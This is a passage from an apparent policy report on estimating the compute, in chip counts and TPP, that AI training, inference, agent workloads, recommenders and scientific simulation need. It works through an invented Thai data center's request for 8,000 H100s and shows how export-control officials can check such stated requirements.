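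Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Measuring spending is an advantage for an export application, because a chip that sits idle between experiments does no operations but still has to be on site, and spending on rented chips tracks chip time fairly well.

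If DeepSeek's final run had taken the same share of its research compute as the three companies' final runs did, the whole project would have needed 12 to 29 million H800-hours. That would take about two to four and a half years on 12 million TPP, instead of five months. DeepSeek has not published its actual share, and a company that learns from others' published work might need fewer experiments than OpenAI did. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's higher share supports it but Z.ai's share does not.

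The compute used in a model's final training run can fall while the total used to develop it rises. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, since its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to sources including Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 40 percent utilization, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy that capacity for nine days. An official who compared OpenAI's chips only with its final runs would conclude that nearly all of them were surplus, though much of the remaining capacity serves customers.

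An applicant therefore needs separate rows for experiments and the final run, and the experiments row should cover only those run at that site. A Chinese developer may do its trial runs on chips at home and rent capacity in Johor only for the final run, in which case multiplying by ten would overstate the compute needed in Johor. The experiments row also makes it easy to hide an inflated request, because nobody can calculate the compute needed for research the customer has not yet planned. The best support for the estimate is the customer's record of how many chip-hours its last project used in total and how many went to the final run.

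## Estimating the compute needed to run a model and for other work

Running a finished model skips the backward pass, so each token takes about two operations per active parameter, where training takes six:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The tokens processed include both the prompt and the answer. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token. A prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 take about 5.8 × 10^14 operations, which an H100 at peak speed would finish in 0.6 seconds. Like the training formula, this one leaves out attention, so it understates the work for very long prompts.

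The formula estimates the number of arithmetic operations fairly well, but the number of chips needed depends much more on how many people use the model at once and how fast they expect answers.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

As with the H20 and the H100, arithmetic speed limits how fast chips read a prompt, and memory bandwidth limits how fast they write an answer, because they have to read the weights from memory again for each new token.

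Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long Kimi K2.6 takes to answer a prompt on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for processing an 8,000-token prompt and another 0.5 milliseconds for generating 1,000 tokens. Loading the weights 1,000 times, once for each token generated, takes 868 milliseconds. If the rack served one person, its arithmetic circuits would be busy less than 0.2 percent of the time.

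The remedy is batching, in which one trip through the weights serves many users. Each additional user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic (for the record of that user's conversation) and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Whichever total is larger sets the pace:

| Users at once | Time to finish everyone's answer | Output tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 |
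| 10 | 0.87 seconds | 11,400 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 667,000 |

The number of operations per answer is the same in every row. Above 869 users, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI finds that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 130 users.

The first rows are somewhat too pessimistic for a mixture-of-experts model, because a small batch uses only some of the groups of weights and the chips need not load the rest. This effect fades quickly as the batch grows. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for one token, but that a large batch may need nearly all 671 billion, because different users' questions use different groups. An estimate for such a model therefore needs the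 number of active parameters to calculate the arithmetic and the total number to calculate the memory traffic.

Real systems fall well short of these calculations. Epoch AI compared its theoretical estimates with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found them five times too optimistic on average, though less so at high volumes. The estimates fit the tests best when they assumed that the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their memory bandwidth. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* puts real systems running a smaller model at 20 to 50 percent of the theoretical best, about the same gap.

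Some techniques have the opposite effect. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### A day of DeepSeek's service

In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models, both of which have 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces them. From noon on February 27, users sent 608 billion tokens and the models wrote 168 billion. For 342 billion of the input tokens, DeepSeek had kept the results of reading the same text earlier, for instance the opening of a continuing conversation, and did not have to compute them again. That leaves:

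(608 − 342 + 168) × 10^9 tokens × 2 × 37 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 operations

A hundred days of this traffic would take about as many operations as pre-training V3 did.

The service ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or about 1,814 chips. These chips could have done 1.55 × 10^23 operations in the day at their 16-bit peak, so utilization was 21 percent. Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, and utilization was 10 percent when measured against the chips' 8-bit peak.

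DeepSeek also reported that a server reading prompts handled about 73,700 tokens per second on average, including the stored ones, and a server writing answers produced about 14,800. At those speeds, reading took 95 servers and writing took 131. Writing accounted for 39 percent of the operations but used 58 percent of the chips. Utilization comes to about 30 percent for reading and 14 percent for writing. This difference is much smaller than the single-user calculation suggests because DeepSeek batched heavily. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, another repost of the same account, each answer arrived at only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which works out to about 90,000 answers in progress at any moment, or 50 per chip.

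An applicant who knew only the model and the traffic could have estimated the chips in several ways:

| Method | H800s |
|---|---|
| Formula, at 16-bit peak speed | 376 |
| Formula, at 40 percent utilization, as for a training run | 940 |
| Speeds from a public benchmark | 1,170 |
| What DeepSeek used on average | 1,814 |
| What DeepSeek used at its busiest | 2,224 |

The benchmark in the third row is from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which measured 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s. Those tests used prompts of about 2,000 tokens and a steady load. DeepSeek's users had conversations averaging about 5,000 tokens and used the service less at night, when the company moved some of the servers to research and training.

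With good traffic records, two sensible methods underestimate the true average by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Mistakes about what to count matter more. Including the stored tokens would have raised the operation count by 79 percent, and using all 671 billion parameters would have given an estimate nearly four times what the chips could do at full speed.

DeepSeek's account is still the best public one to check estimates against, because companies that have since published token counts have not included chip counts. Google has said that it serves about 1.2 billion tokens per second across its platforms, but as Epoch AI points out, nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind such figures are.

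### What the 2026 benchmarks add

Newer chips generate far more tokens per second than DeepSeek's H800s on the same model. In results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, reported in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a server with eight B200s generates 58,582 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, or about 7,300 per chip. DeepSeek's service averaged about 1,070 output tokens per second per H800. The B200 has 2.3 times the H800's TPP and 6.8 times its output, although a benchmark is easier than a live service.

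Putting 7,300 output tokens per second in an application would be a mistake. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed the same chip at 255 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That model has a third more active parameters, which explains little of the 29-fold difference. The SemiAnalysis test used prompts eight times as long as the answers and required that each user receive 75 tokens per second.

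Promised speed matters this much because a fast service has to run small batches. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from November. A Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack system, produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once, and each user got about 32 of them. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161. The slower service produced 61 times as many tokens per second in total, but its users waited longer for the first word. Nine in ten of them waited up to 9 seconds, compared with a fifth of a second on the faster service.

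An applicant can settle most of this by stating the speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that fixes a level of service, such as 20 tokens per second with the first token within ten seconds, and then measures how many users a system can serve at that level.

Estimates also go out of date as software improves. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports a 2.7-fold performance gain on the same hardware from better software alone. An applicant who made an estimate in good faith before such an update would have asked for nearly three times as many chips as the work now needs.

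TPP tracks these gains poorly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index puts a GB300 at eight times the capacity of an H200 for running agents, though the gap in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. The index is calculated rather than measured, and when Epoch AI tested it on a real model, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output. By the same index, the capacity of the world's stock of AI chips for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A fixed amount of TPP therefore supports more inference each year.

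OpenAI has gone further and designed a chip only for inference. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that the chip's design focuses on using the full bandwidth of its memory, and that in OpenAI's tests the chip delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times the output per kilowatt of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks.

### Reasoning models and agents

The other part of the estimate is the number of tokens, which has become the harder part. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If it writes 3,000 tokens of working for a 300-token reply, it generates 3,300 tokens in total, and a customer who counts only the reply will underestimate the number of tokens by a factor of eleven.

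Agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens than a chat does. At each step the software sends the model the whole history of the job, including every file opened and every test result, and the model adds a short instruction. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real programming problems, four times each. On average a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and nearly all of the extra tokens were input.

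The totals varied widely, even for the same problem. The most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Experienced programmers' ratings of each problem's difficulty helped only a little in predicting the totals. Bai and colleagues also had the models forecast their own use. The forecasts correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best and were too low for every model. All eight models are now old, and today's agents take on longer jobs, so the multiples have probably grown.

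The software around the model makes a similar difference. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) reports that its quantum chemistry agent used 28.3 million tokens, while Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, used 110.4 million on the same 17 tasks.

More recent measurements come from recorded sessions. Artificial Analysis uses sessions of up to 200 steps with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens per step, so a 200-step session at that mean would have about 5.4 million input tokens in total. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed 393 coding sessions from SemiAnalysis staff. In their runs with DeepSeek V4 models, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one in ten requests had more than 272,000 input tokens.

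Most of that input is old text, and chips that still hold the earlier results can skip it. For a median-sized request with 95 percent of the input stored, V4-Pro has about 4,800 tokens to process, which takes 4.7 × 10^14 operations. If nothing is stored, it takes 8.7 × 10^15, or 18 times as much. Chips with more memory can store more. Quilici and colleagues found that a server of B300s, which have 50 percent more memory than B200s, could run 384 sessions at once with the results for 91 percent of the input still in fast memory. With 196 sessions on the B200s, the figure was only 73 percent, and much of the rest had to be fetched from slower memory.

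Suppose a software company wants to run V4-Pro for 1,000 engineers. Epoch AI calculates from a report about Meta that the company's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day each. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 5 million output tokens at the prices of a leading American model or 25 million at Kimi's. If each output token comes with 25 input tokens, 80 percent of them stored, as Epoch AI assumes, the software company needs 5.9 × 10^20 operations a day at 1 million output tokens per engineer and 1.5 × 10^22 at 25 million. At DeepSeek's utilization, with the work spread evenly over the day, that takes about 33 to 830 H100s. The remote access threshold falls within this range.

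Last month's records would narrow this range considerably, but not for long. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Six months of that would be a 64-fold increase. Few customers' use will grow that fast, but a plan that covers a year of agent work is a guess about demand, and a tenfold range is a fair reflection of the uncertainty.

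### Recommendation systems

A recommendation system usually works in two passes. The first quickly narrows millions of products, posts or videos to hundreds, and a ranking model then scores each of those.

operations per second = visits per second × items scored per visit × operations per item

A ranking model may be much smaller than a language model. Suppose a social network has 5 billion page loads a day, scores 500 items for each, and uses a ranking model with 50 million weights, which takes 100 million operations per item. The total is 2.5 × 10^20 operations a day, which three H100s could do at peak speed.

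Memory dominates the hardware needs of this older kind of system. The system stores a list of numbers for every user and item and looks these up before doing any arithmetic. A billion users and items with 128 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up 512 billion bytes. Holding them requires the memory of seven H100s, even without extra copies to share the load. Large systems also keep such lists for many other things, such as shops, topics and recent searches, and the lookups jump around in memory, which leaves the arithmetic circuits idle.

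Newer systems are designed more like language models and read a long history of each person's clicks. If the same network scores 2,000 items with a model of a billion weights, it needs 80 times as much arithmetic. That would take about 234 H100s running at peak speed, or over 1,100 at DeepSeek's utilization. Both designs are reasonable for a company of that size, so an estimate from the number of users alone can be wrong by a factor of 80. The Shanghai retailer's 400 H100s in the Johor example would be far more than the first design needs, but a modest number for the second.

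Published fleet sizes don't help much, because companies report all their chips together. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, but its language models and recommenders share those chips. He has also said that Meta ordered chips in 2022 to improve recommendations for its short videos, then doubled the order in case another use came along. This shows that a recommender can justify a very large purchase, and that the buyer may have other uses in mind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists recommender systems among the likely users of the chips that the leading AI companies don't have, but doesn't estimate how many they use.

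This makes it hard for an official to judge the one kind of work that the remote access rule exempts. The most useful things to ask for are the number of items scored per visit and the sizes of the ranking model and the lookup tables, all of which the customer's engineers know.

### Weather, physics and engineering simulation

A simulation divides space into cells and time into steps, and uses the state of each cell's neighbors to calculate how the cell changes in each step.

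operations = cells × time steps × operations per cell per step

A global weather forecast with cells 10 kilometers wide and 100 layers of air has about 510 million cells. In the simplest methods, each time step must be too short for a sound wave to cross a whole cell, which here means about 30 seconds, or 28,800 steps for a ten-day forecast. If each cell takes 5,000 operations per step, the forecast needs 7.3 × 10^16 operations, which an H100 could do in about 20 minutes at its 64-bit peak.

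In practice, that chip would take a day and a half. A typical inner step of a simulation multiplies a list of numbers by a table that is mostly zeros, which requires fetching about six bytes from memory per operation. An H100's memory supplies 3,350 billion bytes per second, enough for about 0.56 trillion operations per second, or less than 1 percent of the chip's 64-bit peak of 60 trillion. The fastest supercomputers also reach only about 1 percent of their peak on HPCG, a standard test of this kind of work.

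| Cell width | Cells | Steps in ten days | Operations | H100s to finish in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5.1 × 10^8 | 28,800 | 7.3 × 10^16 | 37 |
| 5 km | 2.0 × 10^9 | 57,600 | 5.9 × 10^17 | 290 |
| 1 km | 5.1 × 10^10 | 288,000 | 7.3 × 10^19 | 36,500 |

Halving the width of the grid cells multiplies the work by eight, since there are four times as many cells and twice as many time steps. If the layers are also made half as thick, the work grows sixteenfold. Forecasters run the same forecast dozens of times with slightly different starting conditions to gauge its uncertainty, and 50 runs at 10 kilometers would need about 1,800 H100s to finish in an hour.

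These programs traditionally use 64-bit numbers because small errors accumulate over thousands of steps and the important quantity is often a small difference between two large numbers. For example, air pressure near the ground is about 100,000 pascals. A 32-bit number holds about seven digits, so it stores that pressure to about the nearest hundredth of a pascal, and a difference of a tenth of a pascal between two cells could be off by 8 percent. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen digits, which makes this error negligible. Language models can use 8-bit numbers because their answers do not depend on any single product being exact.

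Some scientific programs can use 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its forecasts to 32-bit numbers in 2021, and most programs that simulate the motion of molecules use 32 bits for most calculations. An applicant who claims to need fast 64-bit chips for either use should be able to say which part of the program requires them.

TPP is a poor guide to how fast a chip will run a simulation like this one, because it usually reflects the chip's speed on low-precision numbers and ignores memory bandwidth, which limits the simulation's speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and should run the simulation about 43 percent faster. Many simulations also run on ordinary processors that are not on the AI chip list. Simulation was a central concern when US officials studied military computing needs in the 1990s, and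 the separate supercomputer rule, which limits 64-bit performance, suits it better.

Once the program and the grid are fixed, simulation is the easiest of these workloads to estimate. The customer can time a hundred steps on a few chips and multiply, which should give an estimate within a factor of two. Adding chips eventually stops speeding up the run, because the steps have to run in order and the chips spend more and more of their time exchanging results. The large differences in compute come from the choice of program and grid. For example, the European center uses a method that does more work per step but allows steps of 450 seconds with cells of about 9 kilometers, about 17 times the sound-wave limit.

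The range is wider still in engineering. The number of operations needed to simulate every eddy in the air around a vehicle grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, which is proportional to the vehicle's size and speed, so doubling the speed multiplies the work by eight. No computer can do this for a full-size aircraft, so engineers replace the small eddies with averages. Depending on how many they average, simulating the same wing may take a workstation an afternoon or a supercomputer a week.

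Weather forecasters can now also use trained models that take less compute to run than simulations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on decades of past weather, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. Such models cannot replace simulations for every use, and their developers needed simulations to prepare much of the training data. But an applicant who asks for 1,800 H100s to forecast the weather can expect an official to ask why a single H100 is not enough.

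## Turning the estimates into a number of chips

To turn operations and tokens into an order for chips, an applicant also has to decide how soon the work must finish, how much capacity to keep for busy hours and how many machines may be broken at once. The data center, customers and workloads in the example below are invented. A Thai-owned operator asks for 8,000 H100s, about 127 million TPP, and explains the request in its statement as follows.

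| End use (invented) | Basis | H100s | TPP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model | 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization | 3,250 | 51 |
| Chat service | 500 billion tokens a day, with 1.5 times the average capacity for busy hours | 1,750 | 28 |
| Retailer's recommender system | Customer's own figure | 500 | 8 |
| University simulations | Customer's own figure | 300 | 5 |
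| Spares | 10 percent of the rows above | 580 | 9 |
| **Explained** | | **6,380** | **101** |
| **Unexplained** | | **1,620** | **26** |

For the training row, an H100 at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak does about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, or 3.08 × 10^21 in 90 days:

10^25 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 3,250 chips

The chat row scales down DeepSeek's published day of service, when 1,814 chips on average handled 776 billion tokens, including the input tokens it had stored:

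1,814 × 500 ÷ 776 ≈ 1,170 chips on average, and 1,170 × 1.5 ≈ 1,750 at the busiest time

The 1,620 unexplained chips do not break any rule by themselves, because the 12 million TPP limit applies to capacity that a data center provides to restricted-country companies. But if the operator rented all of them to such companies, that capacity would be more than twice the limit.

If the training customer expects 30 percent utilization and the rest of the statement is unchanged, it needs 4,330 chips. The total with spares rises to about 7,570, which leaves 430 chips unexplained, or 7 million TPP, well below 12 million. The unexplained part equals 12 million TPP at about 32 percent utilization and falls to zero at 27.5 percent.

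### Speed and schedule of the training run

Utilization of 30 or 40 percent is within the usual range for large runs, and a single run can pass through both. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes two pre-training jobs on 9,600 GPUs, during which engineers kept installing more efficient versions of the code. Utilization rose to 1.25 times its starting level in one job and 1.58 times in the other, so a run that began at 30 percent would have reached 37.5 or 47 percent. A customer that has never trained a model this large can reasonably assume 30 percent, while one that has just finished a similar run should use the average it measured.

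The applicant also has to check whether that average already includes interruptions. ByteDance's jobs spent up to 97 percent of the elapsed time on productive training. At 97 percent, a customer that measured the 40 percent only while the run was progressing needs about 3,350 chips to finish on time, 100 more than it would need without interruptions. If the customer divided the useful operations by all the chip-hours, including restarts, the 40 percent already accounts for interruptions.

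The schedule, which the customer chooses, changes the total even more than utilization does. Finishing in 60 days would take 4,870 chips and bring the operator's total to 8,170, more than it asked for. Finishing in 120 days would take 2,440 and leave 2,510 chips unexplained. A short schedule is reasonable when a late model would lose its market, but a customer that has not yet gathered its training data has no obvious need to finish in 60 days.

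The invented statement also doesn't cover any work after the run ends on day 90. Then the run's 3,250 chips and their share of the spares become free, and the unexplained part grows to about 5,200 chips, or 82 million TPP. Spread over a full year, the run would occupy only 800 chips. The operator therefore needs another row for the work that follows, such as the next run or the experiments leading up to it.

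### Average load or peak load

Demand for chat services varies over the day. In the records of hosted models analyzed in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), requests were lowest between about 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, and stayed fairly high into the evening. Buying only enough chips for average demand would keep users waiting every afternoon, so an operator that wants to avoid delays has to buy enough for the peak and leave some idle every night.

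Published ratios of peak to average use vary widely. DeepSeek used 1.23 times as many servers at its busiest as on average. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of peak to average load over a week for three sets of real traffic: 1.7 for a conversation service, 3.0 for a coding service and 4.1 for the BurstGPT dataset.

| Peak factor | Where it comes from | H100s for the chat service |
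|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Average load only | 1,170 |
| 1.23 | DeepSeek's servers, one day | 1,430 |
| 1.5 | The invented statement | 1,750 |
| 1.7 | Conversation traffic, one week | 1,990 |
| 3.0 | Coding traffic, one week | 3,510 |
| 4.1 | BurstGPT, one week | 4,790 |

DeepSeek's factor compares servers in use, while the others compare traffic. DeepSeek put all its servers on the service when daytime load was high, so it may have had no more to add. Its average also includes the slack it kept on each server, because the 1,170 comes from chips in service rather than from a calculation. Multiplying that figure by 3.0 or 4.1 would partly count the same slack twice.

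The reason to have spare chips is that traffic can rise faster than an operator can respond. Yang and colleagues note that the memory a copy of a model needs for its users' conversations can grow 3.2-fold in ten seconds, while starting another copy can take several minutes. One commercial system that adds and removes copies automatically aims by default to keep its chips 60 percent busy, which amounts to buying 1.67 times the chips that average traffic would need if they were fully busy.

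Buying more chips will not remove every queue. In a *TokenScale* (2025) simulation, about a quarter of the requests in one set of traffic still exceeded capacity with three times the throughput needed for the running average. An applicant can reasonably size the order for the daily cycle and let users wait a little during short bursts. For a chat service, this approach supports a factor between 1.2 and 1.7. A factor of 3 needs support from evidence that the service mostly handles code, or from records of the customer's own traffic.

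### The mix of tokens and the limits of memory

The average of 1,170 chips assumes that the customer's users behave like DeepSeek's, for whom 44 percent of tokens were input that the service had already processed and stored. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Year in LLM Serving* that most requests to a platform hosting thousands of models reused either nearly all of their input or almost none. If the invented service could reuse nothing, its chips would have 2.3 times as much input to process. The average would then rise to about 1,800 chips, assuming that the number of chips that process prompts grows in proportion.

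By contrast, the speeds LMSYS measured on H100s give an average of about 750 chips for this service with DeepSeek's mix of tokens. However, LMSYS took its measurements under easier conditions than a live service faces.

An operator may have to buy extra chips for their memory even when it doesn't need their computing power. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model with 24 billion weights takes up 43.9 gigabytes of an H100's memory (all sizes here are in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than ordinary ones). Under a heavy load, the records of users' conversations need another 51 gigabytes, but only 25 are free. The operator has to spread the model over two chips, which a count of operations alone would not explain. Each chip then has 32 to 44 gigabytes unused.

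The effect is largest when many customers each have a private version of a model. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight takes up 671 billion bytes, and a server with eight H100s holds 640 billion, so each copy needs two servers. Twenty customers with private versions would occupy 320 chips, or about 5 million TPP, even if they rarely used them. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, 5,252 of the 9,174 models were private, and many models got little traffic. An operator can share chips among models that are busy at different times, but may be unable to if a customer insists on an immediate answer or separate machines. The invented chat row needs no allowance for this, because DeepSeek's real fleet already had enough memory for its traffic.

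### Spares and failures

A large training run stops when one chip fails, because all the chips work in step. The operator therefore needs spare machines ready to take over, and the number kept varies widely across published accounts.

| Source | Machines in use | Spares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, large job | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 percent |
| ByteDance, smaller job | 128 | 2 | 1.6 percent |
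| Lablup | 60 | 3 | 5 percent |
| LLM360 | 60 | 4 | 7 percent |

ByteDance estimates each machine's daily chance of failure from past records and keeps enough standby machines to cover failures on 99 days in 100. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training a 65-billion-parameter model, describes hardware trouble almost every week. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 B200 servers, including three spares.

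At Lablup's failure rate, the 725 servers in the four working rows of the invented statement would have 3.6 failures a day. Lablup also cites figures for Meta, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta's rate would give 2.7 failures a day for the same 725 servers. At either rate, if every failed server took a week to return, about 3 percent of the servers would be out at any time. The statement's figure of 10 percent would be right only if repairs took about three weeks. Many failures can be fixed much faster. A quarter or more of Lablup's were faults in the links between chips, which a reset clears.

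Resets do not help with machines that are merely slow. Lablup's operators repeatedly took such servers out of training because one slow server holds up all the others. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of all removals, so a new data center with untested machines will probably need more spares in its first months than later.

Ten percent is plausible. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, simulated a month-long training job on 800 GPUs and found that it needed 20 percent more GPUs if each recovery took 40 minutes, and 5 percent more if it took five minutes. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the 99.5 percent server availability they measured at a University of Illinois computing center. ByteDance kept standby machines, and its jobs usually recovered from hardware faults in under two minutes, so the lower figure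 is the better guide for a well-run site.

A company with other clusters, like ByteDance, can refill its standby pool from them, while a single site in Thailand has to wait for replacement parts. This is a reason to allow the site a standby share above 1 percent, though 5 percent would be easier to defend than 10. Lowering the share from 10 percent to 5 leaves another 290 chips unexplained.

### Sharing chips between day and night

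If the chat service has 1,750 chips and uses 1,170 on average, about 580 are free on average. The operator can put them to other work at night, as DeepSeek did. *SageServe* (2025) describes a cloud system that lends out surplus capacity as "spot" machines, which the owner can take back when demand returns. Operators can plan this because the daily pattern repeats. A simple method in *WarmServe* (2025) predicted the peak load in each time window with 92.7 percent accuracy on average.

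The large training run is a poor match for the chips that the chat service leaves free, because it needs thousands of chips on one fast network for 90 days and changing their number twice a day would disrupt it. The university's work suits them much better. On the Illinois system, 70 percent of the jobs sent to GPU servers used a single GPU and ran for about three hours on average. The university's 300 chips running around the clock would use 7,200 chip-hours a day, about half of the 13,900 available. If the university accepts running its jobs mostly at night, the operator can drop the university's row and needs about 6,050 chips in total.

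A university may still have good reason to want its own chips, because researchers often need a result before they can set up the next job. Dedicated research machines tend to be idle much of the time. Cui and colleagues found average utilization of 51 percent on the Illinois center's A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and 20 percent on its newly installed H100s. These figures measure how busy the chips were, not their share of peak speed. If the hypothetical university's jobs keep 150 chips busy on average, it needs about 300 chips at the A100s' rate and 750 at the H100s' rate. But users had barely started to adopt the H100 system, so its rate does little to justify buying more than 300.

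Fine-tuning can also use capacity that the chat service leaves idle from second to second. Yang and colleagues built a system that fine-tunes a model on the same chips that are serving it, and gives memory back to the service as soon as users need it. In their tests on H100s and B200s, at least 99.7 percent of requests still met their speed targets. An applicant that lists fine-tuning in its own row should be able to explain why the fine-tuning can't run alongside the service.

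### Growth over the life of the chips

Chips stay in service for years, and an operator that buys only enough for today's traffic may have to apply again within months. The invented operator's chat traffic would have to grow 84 percent, to about 920 billion tokens a day, to use up the 1,620 unexplained chips with their share of spares. If traffic doubled every year, that would take ten or eleven months.

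Traffic may not grow. Nixon and colleagues' platform served 6.12 billion requests between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily volume rose until late summer and autumn, then fell into early 2026. Over the year, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, so generating a typical answer took less compute by the end. An applicant that extrapolated from the first few months would have overestimated both the traffic and the chips needed per request.

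One platform may have lost customers to competitors while total demand rose, and agents have increased token use sharply elsewhere. But better software can offset growth in traffic. If it made the same chips 2.7 times as productive, as in the benchmark results Nvidia reported, the operator could serve 84 percent more traffic with a third fewer chips than it uses now. A growth allowance is easiest to justify with signed contracts that have start dates. The operator could also order the 6,380 chips now and the rest when the traffic arrives, but it would then need a second application and might face a long wait.

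### How far the total can move

Each row below changes one assumption in the invented statement and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Chips explained | Unexplained | Unexplained TPP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 6,380 | 1,620 | 26 |
| Training at 30 percent utilization | 7,570 | 430 | 7 |
| Training in 60 days | 8,170 | None | None |
| Training in 120 days | 5,490 | 2,510 | 40 |
| Chat peak factor of 1.23 | 6,030 | 1,970 | 31 |
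| Chat peak factor of 3.0 | 8,320 | None | None |
| Spares of 5 percent | 6,090 | 1,910 | 30 |
| Spares of 20 percent | 6,960 | 1,040 | 16 |
| University work at night | 6,050 | 1,950 | 31 |

The table has no row for the recommender because the statement gives no basis for an estimate. The retailer might need a few chips or several hundred, depending on the system's design, so most of the 500 could be unnecessary.

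The assumptions can also all push the estimate in the same direction. With training at 50 percent utilization, a peak factor of 1.23, 5 percent spares and the university's work done at night, the operator needs about 4,760 chips. With 30 percent utilization, a peak factor of 1.7 and 10 percent spares, it needs 7,830, which is close to the 8,000 ordered. Published figures support every number in both versions, so an operator that decided on 8,000 chips first could work backward to defensible assumptions, and its table would look the same as an honest one.

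## Checking whether a stated requirement is true

The Thai operator may have started from its customers' needs or from the 8,000 chips it wanted. To tell which, an official needs facts that the applicant did not choose. These could be figures from other companies' data centers or records from before the application, such as a customer's server logs. After the chips arrive, the official can also check whether customers use them as the applicant said they would.

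### Redoing the estimate before approval

The official should recalculate each row by a different route from the applicant's. The statement gives 10^25 operations for the training run but not the size of the model. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, then the customer needs

10^25 ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^13 tokens

That is 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used, so the official can ask whether the customer has that much text. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens. If the customer can't give a parameter count or a token count, the official has no estimate to check.

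A stated requirement can also be compared with known facilities. DeepSeek's pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours for 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same rate, 10^25 operations would take 8.1 million chip-hours, or about 3,750 chips for 90 days. The operator asked for 3,250 chips, so this row's request looks modest.

The same comparison can't be used to check the chat service's figure, because the operator took that figure from DeepSeek, so the official needs another source. With the operator's allowance for busy hours, the LMSYS benchmark implies a need for 1,125 chips, compared with 1,750 in the statement. The real need probably lies in between, and the gap of about 600 chips is worth asking the operator about.

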